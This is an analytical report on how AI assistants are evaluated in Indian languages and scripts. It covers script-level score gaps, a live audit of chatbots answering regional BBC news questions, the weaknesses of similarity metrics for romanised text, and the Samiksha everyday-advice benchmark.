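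A good compromise is to write questions locally and then translate them into other languages, as MultiLoKo did. For Punjabi, writers in Ludhiana and Lahore could each write questions about everyday life, and editors could put every question into all three scripts, adjusting words that would sound foreign. The results would show how well a model answers questions about each place and how much the script changes its answers. Tests such as IndQA and Samiksha, which start from questions by Indian speakers, could supply some of the material.

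### What an average can hide

Reducing a test's results to a single number can mislead, even if the test is well made. In this invented example, a company compares two assistants on four languages, each in its usual Indian script, and later adds Punjabi's other two scripts. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Language and script | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi, Devanagari | 92 | 87 |
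| Bengali, Bengali script | 90 | 86 |
| Tamil, Tamil script | 88 | 85 |
| Punjabi, Gurmukhi | 86 | 82 |
| **Average of these four** | **89** | **85** |
| Punjabi, Shahmukhi | 42 | 78 |
| Punjabi, romanised | 65 | 80 |
| **Average of all six** | **77** | **83** |

When each language is tested in only one script, A scores higher than B in every row and leads by 4 points. But A gets more than half of the Shahmukhi questions wrong. The company could not learn this from the first four rows, and B would be much better for a reader in Pakistan.

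Adding the missing scripts helps only if the company also looks at the separate scores, because A's average of 77% still sounds respectable. In a benchmark with 30 rows, a fall from 89% to 42% in one row would lower the average by only 1.6 points, which is less than the gap between many competing models.

In MultiLoKo, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o had almost the same average score, but the gap between the best and worst languages was 14 points wider for GPT-4o. In more recent models, the gap between languages depends on the task. NVIDIA and AI4Bharat tested several open models from 2026 in twelve Indian languages. On a translated maths test, the strongest models' scores differed by no more than about 3 points between languages, but on instruction following, the leading models' scores differed by 8.5 to 11.6 points.

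Choosing one script per language can leave out most of a language's readers. NVIDIA and AI4Bharat used a single native script for each language in their training corpus. For Sindhi they chose Devanagari, though most Sindhi speakers live in Pakistan and use a Perso-Arabic script. That may be reasonable for an Indian project, but a test built the same way would not measure how well a model serves those readers. A benchmark report should therefore name the script beside every language, give the score and number of questions for each language-script pair, and show the lowest score as prominently as the average.

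## A live audit of commercial chatbots on regional news

Commercial assistants now often search the web before they answer, so their answers depend on which pages the search returns as well as on how well the model reads the user's language. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), a team based mainly at Stanford University, tested the whole process in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* by asking six chatbots about each day's BBC news for two weeks. Two of the researchers also summarised the work in Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026).

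### How the audit worked

Each day from 9 to 22 February 2026, the team collected top stories from six BBC services: US & Canada (in English), Afrique (in French), Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Gemini 3 Flash then wrote 25 questions a day for each service, in that service's language and with five options per question. The team put all 2,100 questions to six chatbots, which produced 12,600 responses.

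One Hindi question asked when a Lamborghini had crashed on VIP Road in Kanpur, and where on the road it happened. The questions focus on such details because none of the models could have learned them in training, and because a page about a similar event will tend to support a wrong option.

The team sent the questions through each company's API, with the company's own web search switched on. A response counted as correct if it chose the option that matched the BBC article, even if the chatbot found the fact on another page.

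None of the questions was in Punjabi, although the BBC has a Punjabi service that publishes in Gurmukhi. The Hindi questions were in Devanagari, and the paper describes no romanised ones. The audit therefore compares languages but can't measure a script gap.

Answer options made the task easier. On 6 April, the team asked 150 new questions both with and without options, and three model graders marked the open answers. Accuracy was 86.9% with options and about 70% without. The graders agreed closely with one another, but nobody had checked them against human graders, and one of them, Gemini 3 Pro, was also one of the chatbots tested.

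Suzgun and colleagues report that the chatbots ranked in the same order with and without answer options. The figures on their project page, *Commercial AI chatbots are becoming news intermediaries*, don't quite support this. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came second with options and fourth without them. The change is small, since it had led the next two models by only one question, but it's a reason not to read much into narrow leads.

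### Results by language

The table shows the percentage of questions each chatbot answered correctly over the 14 days. All six models date from 2025.

| Model | English | French | Arabic | Russian | Turkish | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.6 | 94.9 | 97.7 | 98.0 | 96.3 | 90.0 |
| Grok 4 | 96.9 | 96.0 | 97.7 | 98.0 | 95.7 | 86.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96.0 | 94.3 | 90.9 | 97.4 | 95.7 | 88.0 |
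| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7 | 90.6 | 91.1 | 90.6 | 92.6 | 82.0 |
| GPT-5 | 88.6 | 85.7 | 87.4 | 86.9 | 85.7 | 75.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 74.3 | 72.0 | 70.6 | 68.3 | 74.3 | 54.6 |
| **Average** | **91.3** | **88.9** | **89.2** | **89.9** | **90.0** | **79.3** |

Every model did worst in Hindi. Excluding GPT-4o mini, which was by far the weakest, the models got about 16% of the Hindi questions wrong and between 5% and 8% in each of the other languages. Arabic and Russian also use non-Latin scripts, so script alone can't explain the gap.

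Each figure for a single model is based on 350 questions, so the sampling error is about ±1.5 points for the highest scores and ±5 for the lowest. Gemini 3 Pro's 2.9-point difference between Arabic and Hindi could be chance, but GPT-5's 13-point difference between English and Hindi is too large to be.

However, each language had its own questions, so the comparison isn't paired. BBC Hindi runs more stories on local events, transport and education, and the chatbots did worse on those topics in every language. When Suzgun and colleagues compared scores within a topic, the Hindi gap shrank but didn't disappear.

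### The merchant mariners question

On 9 February, the team asked GPT-5 in Hindi what percentage of the world's working merchant mariners are Indian, with 5%, 7%, 10%, 12% and 15% as the options. The BBC Hindi article gave 7%. GPT-5 replied in Hindi that the figure was about 10% and cited sagarsandesh.in, which Stanford HAI describes as an English-language industry portal that gave the widely repeated figure of 10–12%.

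GPT-5 evidently interpreted the question correctly, since its reply addressed exactly what the user had asked. The answer was wrong because the search returned a page with a different figure. GPT-5's reasoning from that page was mostly sound, although the page's range of 10–12% supported 12% as well as the 10% it chose, and neither matches the correct figure of 7%. More fluent Hindi wouldn't have helped the model use an article it hadn't retrieved, and a native speaker who reviewed only the wording would have had no reason to object.

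It is less clear that 10% was a bad answer. India's shipping regulator, the Directorate General of Shipping, put India's share of the world's seafarers at 9.35% in *Our Strength*, based on 2017 figures, and at about 12% in a later report. A few months after the audit, the BIMCO and International Chamber of Shipping's *Seafarer Workforce Report* (2026) estimated that India supplied 311,936 of the world's 2,565,580 seafarers, or 12.2%. The equivalent estimates were 6% in 2021 and 5.2% in 2015, according to News On AIR's *India becomes world’s second-largest supplier of seafarers* (2026).

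These figures differ partly because they count different people. The 2026 estimate covers all qualified seafarers available for work, while the question was about those working, so BBC Hindi's 7% may be right by another count. But the question, as printed in English translation, doesn't mention the BBC. A user asking it would probably want the best current estimate, and GPT-5's 10% is closer to 12.2% than the "correct" answer is. The best reply would have said that estimates vary and named the source of each.

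The example still shows how a search can replace a local account with an English one without the user noticing. It also shows that some answers the audit counted as errors disagree with the BBC but aren't necessarily wrong. Suzgun and colleagues don't estimate how many.

### What the chatbots cited

The team told the chatbots to cite their sources and counted the web addresses in every response. Across all six services, English Wikipedia was the most-cited site, and nine of the ten most-cited sites were mainly in English.

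For Hindi questions, English Wikipedia received 3.1% of citations, more than any Hindi outlet. *Hindustan Times*, which publishes in English, was second with 2.5%, followed by the Hindi site of Aaj Tak (2.2%) and the English-language *India Today* (2.1%). Claude accounted for about half of the Aaj Tak citations, so users of the other chatbots would have seen that outlet less often than the average suggests.

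But the top site's share was only 3.1%, which doesn't show that English sites dominated. The paper doesn't give the share of all Hindi-question citations that led to English pages, which would be more useful. The two Gemini models also returned some citations as redirect links that the team's software couldn't trace to a website, so little can be said about the sources behind two of the three best Hindi scores.

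Chatbots could cite English sources heavily and still answer accurately. On Russian questions, they averaged 89.9% accuracy, although English Wikipedia and the *Guardian* together received 5.4% of citations, compared with 2.2% for the leading Russian outlet. English pages may carry the same details more often for Russian news than for village-level news in India.

The chatbots cited at least one source in 86% of Hindi responses, compared with about 94% in English, French and Turkish. Chatbots that cited sources more often were not always more accurate. GPT-5 cited a source in 97.8% of all its responses and got 85.0% of questions right, while Gemini 3 Pro cited one in 84.7% and got 93.7% right.

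### Was the problem the search or the language?

Suzgun and colleagues argue that the Hindi gap comes from failing to find the right pages, not from failing to understand Hindi. Their most helpful evidence comes from asking the questions again with web search off. The search-off figures below are estimates, calculated as GPT-5's score with search minus the reported gain.

| GPT-5 | Search off | Search on | Gain from search |
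|---|---|---|---|
| English questions | about 58% | 88.6% | about 31 points |
| Hindi questions | about 60% | 75.4% | about 15 points |

Without search, GPT-5 did about as well in Hindi as in English. The 13-point gap appeared only when it could search, because searching helped half as much in Hindi. A test without live search would have missed the gap, and a buyer might have concluded that GPT-5 served Hindi and English users equally well.

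A model can score 20% by guessing alone, and more if it knows the background to a story and can rule out some options. This may partly explain a score near 60% on that day's news. It also complicates the comparison, because the 60% could hide a weakness in reading Hindi if the Hindi options happened to be easier to guess.

The team also had three models sort all 1,497 errors by cause. They labelled 38.8% as retrieval failure, meaning that the chatbot found nothing relevant enough, and 32.7% as source divergence, meaning that it found a page on the same topic with different details. The mariners answer is a case of source divergence. The models labelled only 3.3% as misreading a correct source.

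The published rates imply that source divergence accounts for a little under half of the gap in error rates between Hindi and the other five languages. The chatbots made about 434 errors in Hindi, and 38.5% of those, or about 167, were source divergence. That is 8.0% of the Hindi responses, compared with 3.1% of the responses in the other languages. The difference is 4.9 points, while the overall error rate was 10.5 points higher in Hindi. This share is an upper limit for the effect of English pages, since the different source could be another Hindi article or one that covered a different year.

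The labels are approximate. All three models agreed on just over half of the errors, and for 9.4% they gave three different labels, so a fixed order of priority determined the label. A language problem can also be labelled as a search problem. To search for the Kanpur crash, a chatbot has to turn a Hindi question into a query, and a Hindi name can have several Latin spellings. If it uses an unusual one, the search may return nothing useful, and the error will count as retrieval failure. Suzgun and colleagues suggest poor matching of Hindi names as a possible cause.

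They also list four possible reasons the chatbots lean on English sources. English coverage of the events may be more plentiful, the models may have learned mostly from English text, the search engines may rank English pages higher, or the models may phrase their queries in a way that favours English pages. Nobody outside the companies can see enough of the search process to tell these explanations apart.

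The paper's own examples show that wrong answers can have different causes. It includes five from the non-English services to illustrate the switch to English sources. In the Turkish case, however, GPT-5 cited *Sözcü*, a Turkish newspaper, and in the Russian one it relied on Kavkaz.Realii, a Russian-language outlet. In the French case, Grok 4 did use English sources, but they contained the right answer. The question was about land that a Senegalese woman, Anta Madjiguène Ndiaye, administered in Florida from 1813. Grok 4 found the correct grant of 5 acres (2.02 hectares) but chose the option matching a second grant of 350 acres, an error that a better search would not have fixed.

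Giving each chatbot the BBC Hindi article and asking the same question would separate the two explanations more cleanly. If accuracy rose to the level of the other languages, the problem would be finding the article. Any remaining gap would come from reading Hindi or from harder questions. Suzgun and colleagues report no such test, so their claim that comprehension isn't the problem is likely but unproven.

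### Applying the results to other assistants and questions

The team graded answers against one publisher's wording, even where a different answer was defensible. In a question about the length of the India–Bangladesh border, one option matched the article's figure of 2,500 miles and another matched the usual figure of 4,096 km. The team accepted only the first.

The BBC also blocks some AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, and has threatened legal action over unauthorised use of its content. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its responses, while Claude, GPT-5 and GPT-4o mini almost never did. A chatbot may therefore score low partly because its developer complies with the BBC's rules.

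Blocking alone can't easily explain the Hindi gap, since Claude scored above 90% in every other language without ever citing the BBC. Other outlets must usually have carried the same facts, but perhaps fewer of them repeat what BBC Hindi reports. Even Grok 4 cited BBC News only 2.1 times a day on Hindi questions, compared with 7.9 to 9.2 times for each of the other services.

All the queries came from servers in the United States. Search engines adjust results to the user's location, so a chatbot queried from Lucknow might retrieve more Hindi pages than the chatbots in the audit did. Repeating the test from India would show how much location affects the results. The companies also update their models and search systems often, so the February results may not hold for the assistants available in December.

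News questions also differ from requests for advice. Guidance on treating a headache changes slowly, and a good English page may serve a Punjabi speaker well. The audit is more relevant to questions whose answers are local and change over time, such as which hospitals in Ludhiana currently accept an insurance scheme. For these questions, an assistant that relies on a page about another state or an earlier year could give a fluent, well-cited but wrong answer, even if it correctly assumes that the user lives in India.

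Real users also make mistakes in their questions. The team tested the effect of such mistakes only in English, by adding a false detail to each question and an answer option for insufficient information or none of the above. Accuracy fell from 88–96% to 19–70%, depending on the model. Whether false details reduce accuracy more in Hindi than in English is unknown.

Chatbots could do worse in Punjabi than in Hindi in such an audit, because there is less Punjabi text on the web for a search to find. The script could also matter. A query in Shahmukhi may retrieve Pakistani pages and one in Gurmukhi Indian pages, while a query in romanised Punjabi may match few news pages in either script. Testing this would require asking the same questions about local news in all three scripts with live search on, and recording which pages each version retrieved.

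## Romanised answers scored by software and by native speakers

Answers in the news audit could be marked automatically because each question had one right option. Open-ended replies in romanised Hindi have no answer key, and native speakers take a long time to read thousands of them, so developers often use software to score them. *The Invisible Gap*, released in November 2026, compared two such automatic scores with native speakers' judgements. It covers how well models write romanised text, whereas the triage study tested how well they read it.

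### The rewriting task

The team took 142 English exchanges, each a user's query and a reply, from OpenAssistant, a public dataset of assistant conversations. The subjects ranged from debugging to emotional support. Four models rewrote both the query and the reply in romanised Hindi, Telugu and Kannada, at a temperature of 0. The models were Claude Opus 4.8 (2026), GPT-5.5 (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) and Qwen3.5-35B (2026), an open model from Alibaba. Each model produced 426 rewritten replies, for a total of 1,704.

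The prompt required Latin letters throughout but allowed English words where they would sound natural. The Kannada prompt was stricter and also forbade English sentence structure, so the Kannada results aren't quite comparable with the others.

The models had a good English reply to work from, so they didn't have to answer the queries themselves. The study therefore tests whether a model can put existing advice into romanised Hindi, not whether it gives sound advice of its own in romanised Hindi.

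### How the software compares two texts

The two automatic scores are embedding similarity scores, which compare numerical representations of two texts' meaning. Unlike word-matching scores such as BLEU, they can recognise a paraphrase. In an example from *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019), the reference sentence is "people like foreign cars", and BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than the paraphrase "consumers prefer imported cars".

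BGE-M3, described by Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *M3-Embedding*, turns a whole text into one vector, a list of numbers scaled so that the vector has length 1. The similarity of two texts is the inner product of their vectors:

similarity = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ

Real vectors are long, but two numbers are enough to show how similarity is calculated. If the English reply has the vector (0.6, 0.8) and the romanised one has (0.8, 0.6), their similarity is 0.48 + 0.48, or 0.96. If both replies have the vector (0.6, 0.8), it is 0.36 + 0.64, or 1.

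BERTScore represents each token as a vector that depends on the surrounding words. It then matches each token in one text to the most similar token in the other. Averaging the similarity of these matches over the original's tokens gives recall, and averaging it over the rewritten text's tokens gives precision. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. Identical texts again score 1, because every token matches itself perfectly.

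*The Invisible Gap* used both scores to compare each rewritten reply with its English original. A model that returned the English unchanged therefore got a perfect 1.000. Similarity to the English can show that a reply kept the original meaning, but not whether the model changed the language, which was the task.

The paper's own examples show how far the scores can be from a reader's opinion:

| Reply | BGE-M3 similarity | Native speaker's score (out of 12) |
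|---|---|---|
| Claude: natural romanised Hindi | 0.84 | 11 |
| Gemini: Telugu with a Russian word in the middle | 0.81 | 3 |
| Gemini: Kannada containing a word in Telugu script | 0.82 | 2 |
| Qwen: English recipe returned instead of Kannada | 0.98 | 0 |
| Qwen: English text returned instead of Telugu | 1.00 | 0 |

Partial copying also raises the scores, since each English word left in place matches the same word in the original. Across Qwen's replies, the share of English words kept correlated at 0.955 with BERTScore and 0.805 with BGE-M3. A cluster of complete copies, all scoring 1, would raise both correlations, so they may be weaker for models that rarely copy. Still, a developer who tuned a model to raise either score might make it translate less.

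Zhang and colleagues designed BERTScore to compare a text with a reference in the same language, where an exact match is a perfect answer, and tested it on translations. *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* used it this way, with romanised Nepali references. Before further training, its models answered mostly in English, and their non-empty outputs averaged between about 0.53 and 0.59. After training, the averages were 0.75 to 0.76. A romanised reference removes the reward for copying English, but answers in the wrong language still score above 0.5 on average.

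Raw BERTScores are rarely near 0, even for unrelated sentences. Zhang and colleagues therefore offer an optional rescaling, (score − b) ÷ (1 − b), where b is the average score of randomly paired sentences. *The Invisible Gap* did not use it. Rescaling would have lowered the scores of poor replies, but an English copy would still have scored 1.

The scoring models may also have seen too little romanised text to represent it well. BGE-M3 builds on XLM-RoBERTa, an older multilingual model. *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (2019) lists 88 million tokens of romanised Hindi and 39 million of romanised Telugu in that model's training text, but no romanised Kannada or Punjabi. The similarity scores in *The Invisible Gap* fall in the same order, with Hindi highest and Kannada lowest. Its team attributes this order to how much romanised text the four tested models had seen.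 A weakness in the scorer could equally explain it, although Chen and colleagues later trained BGE-M3 on 1.2 billion text pairs in 194 languages, which may have reduced that weakness.

BGE-M3 and BERTScore use different scales. GPT-5.5 averages 0.790 on the first and 0.657 on the second, so a typical reply differs by 0.13 for that reason alone. The team also reports that the two scores differ by more than 0.15 on 44% of replies, but this doesn't support its conclusion that neither can be trusted.

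### Leaked scripts, English copies and loops

Native-script leakage means native-script characters appear in an answer that should be in Latin letters. It occurred mostly in Gemini's replies, while English copies occurred mostly in Qwen's. The table gives the number of affected replies out of 142.

| Model and failure | Hindi | Telugu | Kannada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, leakage | 8 (5.6%) | 24 (16.9%) | 19 (13.4%) |
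| Claude Opus 4.8, leakage | 0 | 3 (2.1%) | 5 (3.5%) |
| GPT-5.5, leakage | 0 | 0 | 2 (1.4%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B, English copy | 3 (2.1%) | 16 (11.3%) | 19 (13.4%) |

Gemini's 16.9% is 24 of 142 replies, with a margin of error running from about 12% to 24%. *The Invisible Gap* describes whole paragraphs in Telugu script, but the 24 replies contain 2,635 Telugu characters in total. That averages about 110 per reply, or a sentence or two, so the whole paragraphs must come from only some of them.

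Some of the stray text was in the wrong native script. Gemini put a Russian word meaning "the only one" into a Telugu reply and mixed Tamil with Telugu in another. A reader who knows the native script might overlook a leaked Telugu word, but the Russian word was unrelated to the language requested.

The rate of English copies in Qwen's Kannada replies is uncertain. The table counts only replies identical to the original. Elsewhere the paper gives 16.2%, which probably includes near-copies, and in one place 30%, without explanation. Some English replies were correct, because a few of the original exchanges were about fixing English grammar or improving an English email.

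Qwen also produced 13 replies that repeated the same word or phrase hundreds of times until it ran out of tokens. No other model did this. BGE-M3 scored these replies between 0.38 and 0.72, and the native speakers rated every one they saw as unusable.

There were probably far more than 13 runaway replies. An appendix reports that 49 of Qwen's 142 Kannada outputs hit the limit of 4,096 tokens. The published token averages match that count, since 93 outputs averaging 541 tokens and 49 outputs of 4,096 tokens give the paper's overall mean of 1,768. If none of those 49 were also English copies, nearly half of Qwen's Kannada outputs were either runaway replies or English copies.

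The study's settings may have made the looping worse. In its model card for Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen recommends a temperature of 0.6 to 1.0, a limit of 32,768 output tokens and, for most tasks, a penalty on words that have already appeared. The study used a temperature of 0 and allowed one eighth as many output tokens. Qwen also warns that a high penalty can occasionally cause a model to mix languages.

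Temperature 0 has caused loops in another model too. In *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs*, Google's Gemma-4-31B translated English into Bodo, a language of north-eastern India, with a chrF++ score of 19.5 at temperature 1. At temperature 0 it repeated itself and scored 1.0. Asking for the output in JSON, a structured data format, prevented this. *The Invisible Gap* also asked for JSON, but Qwen still looped, so temperature may not be the only cause. Rerunning Qwen with the recommended settings would be an easy way to check.

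### Giving invalid answers zero

Leaving failed replies out of an average can flatter a model. If it fails on the hard prompts, the average covers only the easy ones. *The Invisible Gap* instead gives a score of zero to any reply that is empty, identical to the English, caught in a loop, or contains even one native-script character. Accented Latin letters such as ā don't count as leakage. The average then covers all 142 replies:

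average with zeros = (valid replies ÷ all replies) × average of valid replies

The formula can also give the average for valid replies alone. Gemini's Telugu average is 0.630 with 25 invalid replies, so its 117 valid replies averaged 0.630 × 142 ÷ 117, or about 0.76. The paper says the average would rise to about 0.82 without the invalid replies, "indistinguishable" from GPT-5.5's 0.794, but that would require about 33 invalid replies instead of 25. The same calculation for Qwen's Telugu gives 0.67, which agrees with the paper's figure for Qwen's genuine Telugu, so the 0.82 is probably a mistake.

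The next table shows the formula applied to every model. The first number in each pair is the BGE-M3 average with invalid replies counted as zero, and the second is the average without them.

| Model | Invalid replies (of 426) | Hindi | Telugu | Kannada | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 0.828 / 0.828 | 0.794 / 0.794 | 0.749 / 0.760 | 0.790 / 0.794 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9 | 0.837 / 0.837 | 0.789 / 0.812 | 0.733 / 0.760 | 0.786 / 0.803 |
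| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54 | 0.763 / 0.821 | 0.630 / 0.765 | 0.664 / 0.767 | 0.686 / 0.785 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 40 | 0.787 / 0.810 | 0.598 / 0.674 | 0.537 / 0.625 | 0.641 / 0.707 |

The team is right that the rule can change the ranking, although its example is wrong. Without the zeros, Gemini moves from third to first in Kannada, by a small margin, and Claude overtakes GPT-5.5 overall. The similarity scores place GPT-5.5 ahead of Claude only because of Claude's seven extra zeros, though the paper credits the scores with getting that order right.

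One weakness of the rule is that it penalises a single stray character as heavily as a reply entirely in English. It invalidated two of GPT-5.5's Kannada replies because of 21 characters. It also gives Qwen a higher average BERTScore than Gemini (0.587 against 0.578), although the native speakers rated Gemini about twice as highly. If invalid replies are left out, Gemini scores higher, at about 0.66 to Qwen's 0.65.

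The team also doesn't seem to have applied the rule fully. Qwen's 40 invalid replies include 38 English copies, so at most two of the 13 loops can be among them. Most of the loops must have kept their similarity scores, so Qwen's averages are too high.

Reporting the share of invalid replies separately from the quality of the valid ones would be clearer. The Nepali study did something similar for a model that left 91 of 1,000 outputs empty, giving its BERTScore as 0.492 with the empty outputs scored as zero and 0.541 with them excluded. A buyer can then decide how bad each kind of failure is for their users, since Gurmukhi script in a romanised reply matters far more to people who can't read it.

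### What the native speakers thought

Three native speakers, one per language, scored 24 replies each. The team chose many of these 72 replies because they had problems, such as leaked script or a high similarity score for a mostly English reply. It also included replies to difficult creative prompts and some clean replies for comparison.

The reviewers' form covers ten qualities. The paper gives its maximum as 12 points, but the points listed for the ten qualities add up to 25. The published totals use only the five in this table:

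| Quality (maximum points) | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3.5-35B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness (3) | 2.49 | 2.05 | 1.89 | 0.76 |
| Grammar (2) | 1.93 | 1.66 | 1.73 | 0.89 |
| Word choice (2) | 1.97 | 1.70 | 1.54 | 0.93 |
| Register (2) | 1.94 | 1.73 | 1.70 | 1.04 |
| Usability (3) | 2.40 | 2.15 | 2.06 | 0.85 |
| **Total (12)** | **10.73** | **9.30** | **8.91** | **4.48** |

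The five qualities left out include faithfulness to the original and purity of script. A fluent reply that changed the meaning could therefore score well unless the reviewer marked it down for usability.

The reviewers noted problems that no similarity score can detect. They found Gemini too formal in all three languages. In Hindi it used Sanskrit-derived phrases such as *saanskritik mahatva* ("cultural importance") where a friend would use more casual language. The team also found that Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini often kept English sentence structure and put Indian words into it. This preserves the meaning, and therefore the similarity score, but the result reads like a translation.

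GPT-5.5's lead over Claude is much less secure than the paper suggests. The paper attributes most of the 1.43-point gap to naturalness and register, but together they account for less than half of it. Naturalness is the largest part, at 0.44, and register is the smallest, at 0.21. The paper also later says that Claude wrote the most natural prose, which contradicts the reviewers' scores.

The sample is also very small. An even split of the 72 replies would give each model 18, but the language averages and the model averages are only compatible if some models had more replies than others. Qwen probably had about 25, which leaves around 15 for each of the rest. If a model's scores typically vary by 2.5 points from reply to reply, the margin of error on a difference between two models would be about 1.8 points either way, which is more than 1.43.

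The team's method of choosing replies adds a bias that more replies wouldn't fix. The team had nine invalid replies to draw on from Claude and two from GPT-5.5, so Claude's sample may contain more failures. The team acknowledges that the 72 replies don't represent overall failure rates, but still treats their average scores as a measure of the models' quality.

Each language had only one reviewer, so nobody could measure agreement between reviewers. Kannada averaged 7.11 and Telugu 6.89, the reverse of the software's order, but a slightly stricter Telugu reviewer would be enough to explain this. The reviewers also received a reference score from Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models under test. The paper says they scored every reply without relying on it. They probably didn't rely on it much, since their scores differed from it by about 4 points out of 12 on average.

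The low scores for Qwen are more convincing. It averaged 8.28 in Hindi, 4.07 in Telugu and 2.86 in Kannada. Selecting failed replies must have lowered these figures, but the English copies and runaway outputs in the full set also suggest poor performance.

### The ratio of 357

The paper claims that the automatic scores understate the gap between GPT-5.5 and Claude by a factor of 357. This figure comes from dividing the native speakers' gap of 1.43 by the BGE-M3 gap of 0.004. But the native speakers scored replies out of 12, while the maximum BGE-M3 score is 1. The ratio therefore depends on the choice of scale, and scoring the same replies out of 120 would have raised it to 3,570.

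As a fraction of the 12-point scale, the native speakers' gap of 1.43 is 0.119, about 30 times the BGE-M3 gap of 0.004. Even that ratio overstates the difference in the paper's favour, because the similarity scores use only a small part of their scale. The native speakers' scores for GPT-5.5 and Claude differ by 23% of the range between the best and worst model (1.43 of 6.25 points), and the BGE-M3 scores differ by about 3% of theirs (0.004 of 0.149). Measured this way, the native speakers' gap is between 8 and 9 times as large.

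None of these ratios is a fair comparison, because the scores come from different sets of replies. The 0.004 is based on all 426 replies per model, including those that scored zero, while the 1.43 is based on perhaps 15 replies per model, which the team had picked partly for their faults. A fair test would check how well the similarity scores for the same 72 replies track the reviewers' scores.

### From rewriting to answering

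The case against scoring romanised text by its similarity to English follows from how the scores work, so it doesn't depend on any of these samples. The failure counts are also fairly reliable, because they cover all 1,704 replies. Gemini leaked native script in 51 of 426 replies and GPT-5.5 in 2, a difference too large to be chance. It is uncertain how often the same failures would occur when people ask an assistant real questions.

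A user who types a question in romanised Punjabi gives the model no English reply to copy, so exact copies should largely disappear. The model could still answer in English, and comparing its answer with an original would no longer catch this. *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* used a simpler check, flagging an output as English when at least 15% of its words were on a list of 111 common English words. The check flagged none of the 922 reference answers long enough to test, but the team had screened the list against those same answers. Such a list needs care in Indian languages, because in romanised Hindi, for example, *the* can mean "were" and *is* can mean "this".

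Leakage is easier to catch because a few lines of code can search a reply for Gurmukhi or Perso-Arabic characters. This works equally well on rewritten texts and answers to questions.

Asking for romanised text directly may also cause part of the trouble. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* reports a small human comparison in which translating directly from English into romanised text left more English untranslated and introduced more invented content than translating into native script and then transliterating. A developer could build the same two steps into an assistant, but its replies would be slower.

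*IndicTalk* (Gawande and Singh, 2026) found a similar weakness in conversations that a model wrote from scratch. GPT-OSS-120B (2025) wrote conversations mixing English with one of nine Indian languages, in native script and in Latin letters. Two or three native or highly proficient speakers rated each conversation, and they preferred the native-script versions in every language except Hindi. But only the native-script conversations had passed an automatic check on how well they mixed the two languages, so stricter filtering may explain some of the difference.

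Neither *The Invisible Gap* nor *IndicTalk* includes Punjabi. The nearest evidence comes from NVIDIA and AI4Bharat, who used Gemma-4-31B to translate text into native scripts. In an early sample, software flagged text in an unexpected script in 19% of Punjabi documents, compared with 0.4% of Hindi ones. Some of that text, such as names or code, may have belonged there. The same model then transliterated accepted native-script text into Latin letters and approved 94% of its Punjabi output and 91% of its Hindi output at the first attempt. The 94% is weak evidence of quality because the approval came from the model rather than a Punjabi speaker.

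## Everyday questions written and judged by speakers of Indian languages

Samiksha, a benchmark from India, tests whether models give good advice on everyday questions about health, law, money and education. *The Invisible Gap* doesn't show this because its models rewrote finished replies. Speakers of 11 languages, including Punjabi, wrote Samiksha's questions, and native speakers judged the models' answers.

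Three organisations built it. Karya pays people from low-income communities, most of them in India, to do data work. The Collective Intelligence Project tries to give the public a say in how AI is evaluated and governed. Microsoft Research India advised on the method and ran the automatic grading. They released the first results in December 2025, according to Karya's *End of The Year 2025*.

### From interviews to questions

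For *Samiksha*, Bhat, Hamna and colleagues first interviewed 14 civil-society organisations that work with Indian communities, though the paper's counts for the four subjects add up to 13. Seven of the organisations already ran chatbots. The interviewees described what people ask and what makes an answer good or bad, and the team drew eight topics per subject from its notes, such as maternal health, digital finance, and property and inheritance.

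Karya then trained workers to write questions they would ask an expert or a chatbot. In one Marathi question, the writer prefers computing but their family wants them to become a doctor, and they ask how to decide. Language experts rejected questions that were vague, copied the examples or sounded like exam questions. This left 23,785 questions in 11 languages, including Indian English, with about 540 for each combination of subject and language.

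*Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) reports two weaknesses of this approach from a pilot in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. Workers imitated the examples they saw, so a sample question about snake bites led to several about rat bites. Their questions also contained much more detail than queries from the logs of a real health chatbot. Samiksha may therefore be easier than real use, where people send fragments like the WhatsApp messages in the maternal-health study.

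The team gave the questions to 17 models from 2024 and 2025 and told each to answer in the question's language in at most 400 words. The prompt didn't mention India or the user's location, which affected some of the results.

### The four-part score

Reviewers judged answers from 14 models in two ways. They rated some answers individually on four qualities, and they compared others in pairs, choosing the better of two answers to the same question. They gave 31,898 individual ratings, about 4,000 for each of five models and 1,000 for each of the rest.

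| Quality | What the reviewer chooses | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Any of four problems: irrelevant material, doesn't fully answer, repetitive or too long, missing details or too short | 3 for no problems, 2 for one, 1 for two or more |
| Language | Any of four problems: spelling or grammar, bad word choice, poor flow, hard to understand | 3 for no problems, 2 for one, 1 for two or more |
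| Trust | Would trust it completely, would check it first, or would want an expert to check it | 3, 2 or 1 |
| Local knowledge | Complete, partial or no understanding of the local context, or unable to judge | 3, 2, 1 or −1 |

The overall score is the average of the four:

overall score = (content + language + trust + local knowledge) ÷ 4

One Punjabi question in Bhat and colleagues' paper asks which organisation a person should contact if their pension doesn't arrive on time. Suppose a model replies in good Punjabi that they should contact "the pension office", without naming one. A reviewer might tick "missing details" (2 points for content), find no language problems (3), want to check the answer first (2) and see a partial understanding of the local context (2). The overall score would be (2 + 3 + 2 + 2) ÷ 4, or 2.25.

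A second reviewer with the same opinion might also tick "doesn't fully answer", which describes nearly the same fault. The content score then drops to 1 and the overall score to 2.0. That quarter-point drop is as large as the gap between the best and worst of the 14 models, so small differences in how reviewers use the boxes could matter a lot.

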